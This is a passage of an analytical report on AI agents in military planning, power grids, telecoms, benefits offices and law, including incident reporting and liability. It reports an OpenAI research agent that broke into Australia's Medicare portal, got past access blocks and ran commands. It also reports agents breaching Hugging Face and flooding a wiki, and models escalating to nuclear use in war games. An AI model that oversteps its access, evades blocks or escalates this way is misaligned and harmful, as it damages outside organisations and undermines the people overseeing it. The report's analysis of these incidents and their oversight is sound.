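A thousand runs without a casualty would normally put the true rate below about 0.3%, but that limit applies only to the simulated village. If there is a 20% chance that families have returned to the real village, there is the same chance of shelling an inhabited village, and more runs would not reveal it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) identifies early mission analysis as the phase that needs the most precision, because mistakes there make flawed options much more likely.

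Some research systems add agents to check the plan. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that uses a Pathfinder, an Analyst, a Planner and a Validator, then tests the plan in a simulated battle against an opponent. This should help catch an impossible route, but a checker that relies on the same false report as the planner will probably accept the plan.

The simulated enemy's behavior is another assumption. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) tested planning methods on 50 synthetic scenarios. When the enemy could sample eight responses and choose one, the planners' win rate fell from 92% to 82%. A council of five proposing agents, with criticism and revision, also won 82%. The drop is only five scenarios, but it shows that a plan's score can depend on how clever the simulated opponent is designed to be.

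The headquarters could require every claim to keep its date and source through all four steps. An ordinary program could then block an order that relies on a three-day-old report about civilians.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also used language models to play national leaders. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and others in 2024, eight agents representing invented countries chose from 27 actions on each day of a 14-day crisis. All five models tested tended to escalate, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the US and China. The models tested in these studies are now obsolete.

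*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 with less random output, and to 2.76 with a prompt telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models are premature. The results do show that simple settings affect escalation, but the game didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so an agent that did very little could score well.

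More recent models escalated far more in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose any of the eight options that made a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's random accidents turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

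GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, but chose actual use in under 2%. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of this gap may reflect the countries' real policies. The paper also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike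 far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The 95% and the 2% are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

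Counting explains perhaps half of the 95%. The rest probably comes from the game, in which models faced an escalating opponent, played leaders with assigned personalities and could win or lose.

### How far war games apply to staff work

None of these studies tested a team of agents doing staff work. The models played leaders or advised them on a single choice, whereas a planning agent mostly summarises reports and compares options for someone else. The games also supplied the facts, so they couldn't test whether an agent would omit the date when summarising a patrol report. The 95% doesn't measure the chance that a planning system will recommend a nuclear strike.

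The findings on consistency probably carry over better. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of prompts. In 24% of cases, the answers switched between conventional and nuclear action, or between nuclear action and no escalation. An officer who asks only once can't tell that the next answer might differ. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

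A better test would give real staff teams the same simulated reports with and without the agents, repeat each case, vary the deadline, and plant false or outdated facts. It would mainly measure how often a bad assumption reached the commander. Armed forces may have run such tests, but they haven't published the results.

### Rules on human judgement over force

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having pledged in some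 form to keep people in control of decisions to use these weapons.

According to the Department of War, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders make every decision. It is therefore probably not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though its agents may influence which targets a commander considers. In the village example, a person approves the order, which satisfies the rule, but the commander's judgement is based on a false statement from the first agent. Time pressure makes this worse, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

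### The dispute over permitted uses

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the January strategy required contracts to permit "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept the new term, and the company refused two days later. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

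The government went beyond ending a contract when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the evidence behind these actions "slim" and set the designation aside in August.

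A separate case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) records that in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. The majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

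The two sides disagree about who should set limits beyond the law. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic objected that its models could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how its forces fight. But the directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not a statute, so under an "any lawful use" clause the department could loosen some of the limits itself.

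The dispute also shows a risk of building a team of agents on a single model. If the department had to remove the model that all four planning agents ran on, it would need to replace and retest them together.

### The case for speed and the case for restraint

According to the January strategy, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The case for this is serious, because a headquarters that plans more slowly than its enemy may lose people while it deliberates, and use by real operators reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. Elbaum and Panter add that officials will use these models anyway, so teaching officials to use safer settings may achieve more than warning them.

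The case for restraint is that a shell can't be called back once it is fired, and the people in the village had no say in whether the headquarters used agents. Only an expert would notice the kind of errors made in the Air Force's second experiment. The National Security Agency, which is in the same department as the Air Force, also co-signed the six-agency guidance that puts containing risk ahead of efficiency.

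Both arguments depend on the task. If an agent schedules a supply flight badly, the usual result is a delay, and staff can often correct the schedule before take-off, so it makes sense to experiment quickly with scheduling. Sending a drone to look again at the road past the village might take fifteen minutes. If the options agent saves about as much time as the Air Force's tools did, the headquarters could make that check and be no slower than before.

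## Introducing agents into critical infrastructure and public services

Staff at the headquarters near the village could spare fifteen minutes to check the road again. Electricity network operators sometimes have only seconds, because a line that fails pushes its load onto other lines. Their networks already have safety systems that work without agents, and any new software has to fit around them.

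### From advice to action in a control room

Suppose one power line reaches 96% of its limit on a hot evening. A utility could give agents authority over the problem in four steps.

| Step | What the agents may do | On the hot evening |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Read data and reply | The operator asks which lines are close to their limits |
| Recommend | Propose an action and show the evidence | The agents suggest moving some load to another line |
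| Act after approval | Prepare commands and send them once a person accepts | The operator approves the switching sequence |
| Act alone within fixed limits | Send certain commands without asking | The agents may change the voltage by 1%, but may not open a switch |

aLLarMa, a free demonstration from the electricity research institute EPRI (2026), belongs to the first step. Operators ask the assistant plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network. Telecommunications companies use numbered levels for a similar progression. *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (2025) puts their industry at levels 2 and 3, which involve partial autonomy, and moving towards level 4.

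An operator who gets a wrong answer can still look at the original display. At the third step, approval is the last human check, and reviewers miss mistakes. At the fourth, only the limits can stop a mistake from reaching the equipment, so their wording matters. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) counts a voltage more than 5% from its normal value as a violation. Five consecutive 1% increases raise the voltage by 5.1%, so the utility has to limit the total change as well as each command.

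### Safety systems that agents cannot override

A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker if the current gets dangerously high. It acts in a fraction of a second, while a language model usually needs several seconds to respond. Engineers can also test a relay's fixed rule against known conditions far more thoroughly than they can test an agent's behaviour.

The relay is useful mainly because it fails for different reasons than the agents do. Suppose the agents send a dangerous command once in 1,000 actions, and the relay fails to respond once in 10,000 dangerous conditions. If those failures are independent, both happen together once in 10 million actions. If the agents can also change the relay's settings, one misunderstanding could cause both failures, and the risk could approach one in 1,000. The agents' credentials should therefore not let them change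 the relay.

Relays protect equipment better than they protect the electricity supply. Suppose two identical lines supply a town, each carrying 60% of its limit. If a bad command disconnects one, the other has to carry 120%, so its relay disconnects it too. The town loses power even though both relays worked correctly. An operator therefore also needs to check how a command would affect the rest of the network before sending it.

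### Official guidance on industrial control

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US agency CISA and eight partners, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The document's four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The advice is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, whereas the later six-agency guidance covers agents in any setting.

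The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They say language models typically run in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the control network, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery. They also prefer that the control network push data out, so that the AI system has no permanent route into that network.

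The agencies advise limiting AI systems' direct control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. That only works if staff can still run the plant by hand, so the agencies recommend maintaining those skills and training staff to check AI output against other sensors.

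Testing should start on separate equipment and move to more realistic systems, including real hardware, before production. The agencies also want buyers to be able to switch off AI features that vendors build into devices. These recommendations don't ban the fourth step, but they make it hard to justify for a language model wherever a wrong command could injure someone.

### Electricity: simulated repairs and a live planning system

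*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a multi-agent research system that looks for electrical violations in a simulated network and works out how to remove them. It pairs language models with numerical solvers, which calculate the voltages and flows an action would produce. It also varies how much detail the models receive so that a large network fits into their context. The paper calls the system an exploration, not a production-ready product.

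A test of a related single agent suggests why the solver matters. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* presents GridDebugAgent, which proposes a repair, applies it to a simulated network, reads the solver's results and tries again. For comparison, a language model without this loop got one attempt at each fault. It removed every violation in 0%, 23.1% and 0% of cases across three groups of tests. In the last group, the number of violations fell only from 321 to 317. These results suggest that one unchecked attempt is a poor way to repair a grid, although the agent was built on GPT-4o and newer models would probably do better.

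A solver is reliable only if its map of the network is accurate. If a crew opened a switch this morning and the map still shows it closed, the solver may approve a harmful command. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports a warning from researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that stale data could lead agents to invalid answers and possibly cascading failures.

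The clearest live deployment is at the California ISO (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and transmission lines ask CAISO for permission to take equipment out of service. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission lines, and staff have to check that the outages won't leave the grid short of power.

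CAISO's system, built with the software company OATI, has one agent that reviews requests overnight, another that answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third that watches critical outages and raises alerts. Other agents combine these jobs, and all the agents share context through an orchestrator. The agents read operational data, but none of their described jobs involves operating a switch or generator. People keep final authority, so the system is at the first two steps.

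The agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes a night, or about one a second. Staff take around 40 hours to review a day's 700 requests, or 3.4 minutes each. If they spent two minutes checking each of the agents' results, the work would still take 23 hours. Reading only the flagged requests would be much faster, but if ten requests a night contained a serious conflict and the agents flagged nine, nobody would review the tenth.

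Khuhro, who works for OATI, gives figures for speed but none for missed conflicts. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developers used synthetic test cases during the pilot, and that grid operators then tested each of four agents separately. Separate tests are a sensible start, but they can't reveal errors that occur when one agent hands work to another.

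Many utilities are less prepared. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. FERC's *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation on the US energy regulator's website, proposes an agent for grid planning that leaves the calculations to existing simulators and logs every step. Planning is a good place to try such an agent because engineers have time to rerun a suspicious result.

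### Telecommunications: designs and one private network

Much of the telecommunications work is still at the design stage. *Large language models for optical network O&M* (2026) proposes a supervisor agent that divides work among agents for setting up channels, improving performance and handling faults. It leaves trials in operational networks to future work. In *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026), a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) checks each action before it reaches the live network. If the copy is out of date, this check has the same weakness as the grid solver. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists reliability, invented output and delay as remaining problems for multi-agent network management.

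The best live example is at the Chinese technology company Baidu. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that manage faults across millions of optical links in Baidu's AI data centres. On ten weeks of field data, the system reached an F1 score of 97.7%, and the paper reports over 60% fewer fault incidents.

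An F1 score alone doesn't show how many faults the system missed. If the 97.7% refers to fault detection and there were no false alarms, the system would have missed about 4.5% of faults. The fall in incidents is more useful to an operator, although new hardware or a quieter period could also reduce incidents.

Baidu runs these links for its own computing, so a failed link can interrupt a computing job. A fault in a public telephone network can stop someone from calling an ambulance. The result is good evidence that agents can help with a very large network, but it doesn't establish that a public carrier could safely give them the same freedom.

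### The AI Cyber Challenge

Critical infrastructure also depends on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in such software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on model use for about 143 hours of autonomous work.

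The systems searched whole programs for flaws, examined recent code changes, judged whether another tool's warning was real, and combined the evidence on each flaw into one report. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, such as one that crashed the program. A repair had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real programs. Together, the teams found 54 of them and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects an earlier total of 70 planted flaws, which some accounts still use. It also reports that the teams found 18 flaws nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws and 12 patches in the competition's records.

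DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the widely quoted cost of $152 per task as the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a combined report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws, which covers spending on failed attempts and on flaws that several teams found. A utility budgeting for finding flaws would learn more from the $6,600 figure, though its own software could be easier or harder to search.

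The designs varied, so the contest doesn't show that teams of agents beat other designs. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined conventional tools with many AI components, including eight patching agents. Trail of Bits came second with mostly fixed workflows that called a language model only where conventional tools were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to stability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the systems, and another system stopped permanently when its main scheduler ran out of memory.

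The errors in patches are more worrying for infrastructure. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave two general patching agents the planted flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Even the more accurate finalists got 16–21% of their patches wrong. A water company that installed such a patch might believe it had removed a flaw that was still there, or find that a pump controller behaved differently.

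Since the final, the teams have moved on to real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of a $1.4 million fund for this work. Infrastructure companies have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department.

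All seven systems were due for public release, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems were built for large cloud budgets, which small software projects don't have. Utilities can still benefit without running them, because repairs to a shared program reach everyone who installs the update. But many industrial devices are hard to update, so a flaw can remain in a substation long after someone has repaired the public code.

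### Pilots in public services

Government pilots are mostly at the first of the four steps. The UK's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services but doesn't decide claims. For its web pilot, the team ran 99 usability tests, analysed 576 surveys and scored 1,084 answers by hand, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In a later test in the GOV.UK app, 641 people had access for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives an average response time of 10.7 seconds and describes the government as still exploring agents that complete transactions.

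Even checking 1,084 answers can miss rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 wrongly told people that they didn't qualify for a benefit, there would be a 34% chance that none of the 1,084 contained that mistake. Someone who believes such an answer may never apply. They would then have no refusal to appeal, and the benefits office would have no record of the mistake.

The UK has also announced more ambitious agents in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. The plan has three stages, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", and the first involved user research and early prototypes. The pilot of an assistant developed with Anthropic was near its end in March 2026. A minister said that month that the evaluation would come after the pilot, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

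The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in a six-month trial involving 3,549 staff. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day. The trial focused on central office roles, so it provides no evidence on whether an agent can judge a benefits claim fairly. None of these evaluations covers a live team of agents that decides on benefits, tax or licences, and there is very little evidence for using one.

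### How one fault can refuse many people

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates what such an evaluation would need to measure. It receives 10,000 claims a week and normally refuses 30% of them. A document agent reads each form, an eligibility agent applies the rules, and a third agent writes the decision letter. When a new form moves the box for annual income, the document agent starts reading the yearly figure as monthly. The eligibility agent then applies the rules correctly to the wrong income and refuses everyone who used the new form.

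If 2,000 people used it that week, 1,400 of them should have received the benefit. A caseworker who made the same mistake and handled 50 claims would have wrongly refused about seven people. For some of the 1,400, a delay of a few weeks could mean missing a rent payment.

Appeals would correct only part of the damage. If one in ten of these people appealed, 1,260 would remain without money they were entitled to. If the letter stated the income the agent used and the document it came from, instead of only "income too high", many of them could see at once what the agent had misread. The person who hears the appeal also needs the original form, not just an agent's reading of it. Once one appeal exposes the fault, the office should recheck every claim that the same version handled, including those of people who never complained.

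The office could also let agents approve claims but leave every refusal to a person. At ten minutes each, reviewing 3,000 refusals a week would take 500 hours, or about 14 full-time staff. This is expensive and works only if reviewers read the form rather than just accept the agents' summary. It also wouldn't catch wrongful approvals, which can hurt people too if the office later demands the money back.

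An ordinary program could stop automatic decisions when the office's refusal rate jumps, roughly as a relay protects a power line. The new form would raise that rate from 30% to 44%, which is easy to detect. A fault that affected only 100 seasonal workers a week would raise it to 30.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The office would have to track refusals for seasonal workers separately to notice that it was turning all of them away.

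## Legal duties, incident reports and liability

The seasonal workers whom the benefits office wrongly refused would ask a lawyer who had to prevent the mistake and who has to pay for it. Most duties to prevent such mistakes fall on the provider and the deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. An organisation that builds its own agents, like the invented hospital, can be both. Older laws on data protection, discrimination and negligence already apply to agents, although legislators wrote them with people and ordinary software in mind. The EU's AI Act adds the most detailed duties that apply across sectors.

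### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

A system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and an outside body has to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, critical infrastructure or eligibility for public benefits. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception never covers systems that profile people. The Act does not apply to purely military systems.

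| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Reduces risks, documents the system and shows that it meets the rules | Follows the instructions; public bodies also assess the effect on people's rights |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
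| After release | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents to the authorities | Monitors use and tells the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |

Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the delay as part of a "regulatory retreat".

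EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's finding on someone's eligibility could count as a fully automated decision if the caseworker who signs the letter relies heavily on it.

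### What is a general agent for?

Whether a system falls under the listed uses depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for a program that ranks job applications, but badly for a general agent that can both book meeting rooms and rank applicants.

Suppose the benefits office builds its three agents using a general-purpose model rented from one company, a form-reading agent bought from another, and a third company's harness, sold for "any office workflow". Its staff write the prompt that applies the benefit rules. None of the suppliers has mentioned benefits as a use for its product. Under the Act, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The office would therefore probably have to document and assess a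 system whose main component it cannot inspect.

A company that supplies parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and assistance it will give. Free, open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The original provider of a system can also avoid the duty to cooperate by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a careful office would check for that statement before signing anything.

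It makes more sense to treat the three agents as one system under the Act than to assess each separately, because together they decide the claim. If the office assessed the document agent alone, that agent might escape the high-risk label, since reading a form looks like a narrow procedural task. Yet it misread the annual income and caused all 1,400 wrongful refusals. The Act has no separate category for agents, and courts have not had a chance to settle whether they should be assessed together because the high-risk duties don't yet apply.

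### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance, make named people accountable, test and monitor the system, and tell users what they are responsible for. It also discusses how developers, tool suppliers and deployers should divide responsibility. This guidance is more useful to someone assembling agents from parts than the EU's definition of purpose, but it is voluntary.

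The US work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers the security and identity of agents and the protocols that connect them. NIST is also drafting "overlays", which are sets of controls selected from its existing security catalogue, with one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

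| Instrument | Binding? | How it treats agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | As part of a system with an intended purpose |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Through the model they run on |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Directly |
| NIST's standards and overlays for agents | No, for private companies | Directly, with much still in draft |

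Voluntary guidance can gain legal force indirectly. A hospital can write it into a supplier's contract, and an injured patient can cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

### The Medicare portal incident

The best-documented test of reporting duties involved an organisation that had not chosen to use an agent. In June 2026, OpenAI staff asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal.

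The agent got the server to run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. According to the AI Incident Database entry, the agent also reportedly got past repeated access blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive.

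The dates below come from documents tabled in parliament and from press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
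| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the incident | 98 |

Apparently nobody knew about the incident for the first 55 days. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of old runs and found the incident, then took another 29 days to notify the agency. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information, and agreed that the breach might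 never have come to light without the email.

The government was responsible for the last 14 days. The tabled documents show that the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led an official review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and poorly suited to recognising a new kind of incident.

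The evidence suggests that the Medicare case involved one agent. The tabled documents describe a single agent, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review refer to one "non-public OpenAI model". Some reports use the plural, including Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also refers to "models", but that apology covers several government websites. The case is therefore evidence about a single agent with live internet access, and nothing in it suggests that a handoff between agents failed.

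### Would existing duties have required a report?

Each duty in the table below requires someone to report something. None clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does it fit the Medicare incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for severe disruption of infrastructure | No. The access was in Australia, and the agent was a research tool |
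| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, for an unreleased model and a breach outside the EU |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation holding personal data, to the regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Apparently not, since nobody has found that personal data was exposed |
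| Australia's critical-infrastructure law | The operator of a critical asset, to the Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one | It places no duty on the owner of the intruding agent |

The two Australian duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach. That makes sense for an ordinary attack, because the attacker won't report it and the victim is usually the first to find out. In this case the developer knew first, and the victim might never have found out. The EU duties fall on developers and providers, but the report goes to an authority, and the organisation whose server the agent entered has no right under those duties to be told.

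A contract could fill part of this gap by requiring the hospital's model supplier to telephone a named person within 24 hours of finding unauthorised activity. Services Australia could not have relied on such a clause because it had no contract with OpenAI for this research task.

A short reporting deadline alone would not have prevented a long delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day it recorded the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 58 days after the agent entered the portal. A deadline that starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives careless companies a reason not to look for one, and looking can be expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. It has notified over 100 organisations worldwide,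 according to Information Age. A reporting duty therefore has to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run.

How a company classifies an incident can also affect who learns of it. OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company classed this as misalignment, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. According to the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had traditionally reported misalignment in research publications. The wiki's owner would be unlikely to read those. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. A reporting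 rule based on an incident's effect on outsiders would cover both cases, however the developer classified them.

Australia has moved towards mandatory AI safety reporting but doesn't require it yet. The review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no duty and set no start date. Legislation is due in 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties.

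OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. As a further check, the inquiry proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Those experts might shorten the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, and could press for better monitoring.

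The new law should also specify who receives a report. Under Australia's existing policy, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, each agency handles AI harms in its own field. The Medicare incident crossed several fields because it involved health statistics, cybersecurity and the behaviour of an AI model. A single reporting point that forwarded the notice to the affected organisation and the relevant agencies would have been much better than a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

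### Who may have to pay

People learn from incident reports that something went wrong, but compensation depends on liability. Suppose the patient on warfarin bleeds after taking the antibiotic and suffers a £200,000 loss. The patient could claim against the hospital that deployed the medicines system, the integrator that assembled it, the developer of the model, and the pharmacist who approved the order.

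The hospital is the easiest party to sue. It owes its patients a duty of care, and English law does not always let an organisation escape that duty by giving the work to someone else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for a contractor's carelessness during a school swimming lesson. A court would probably be at least as reluctant to let a hospital blame its own software. The patient wouldn't have to prove which of the four agents missed the letter, but would still have to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that the hospital never tested the system on scanned documents.

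In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about refunds. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The case was a small claim about one chatbot, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to argue against in a case with several agents.

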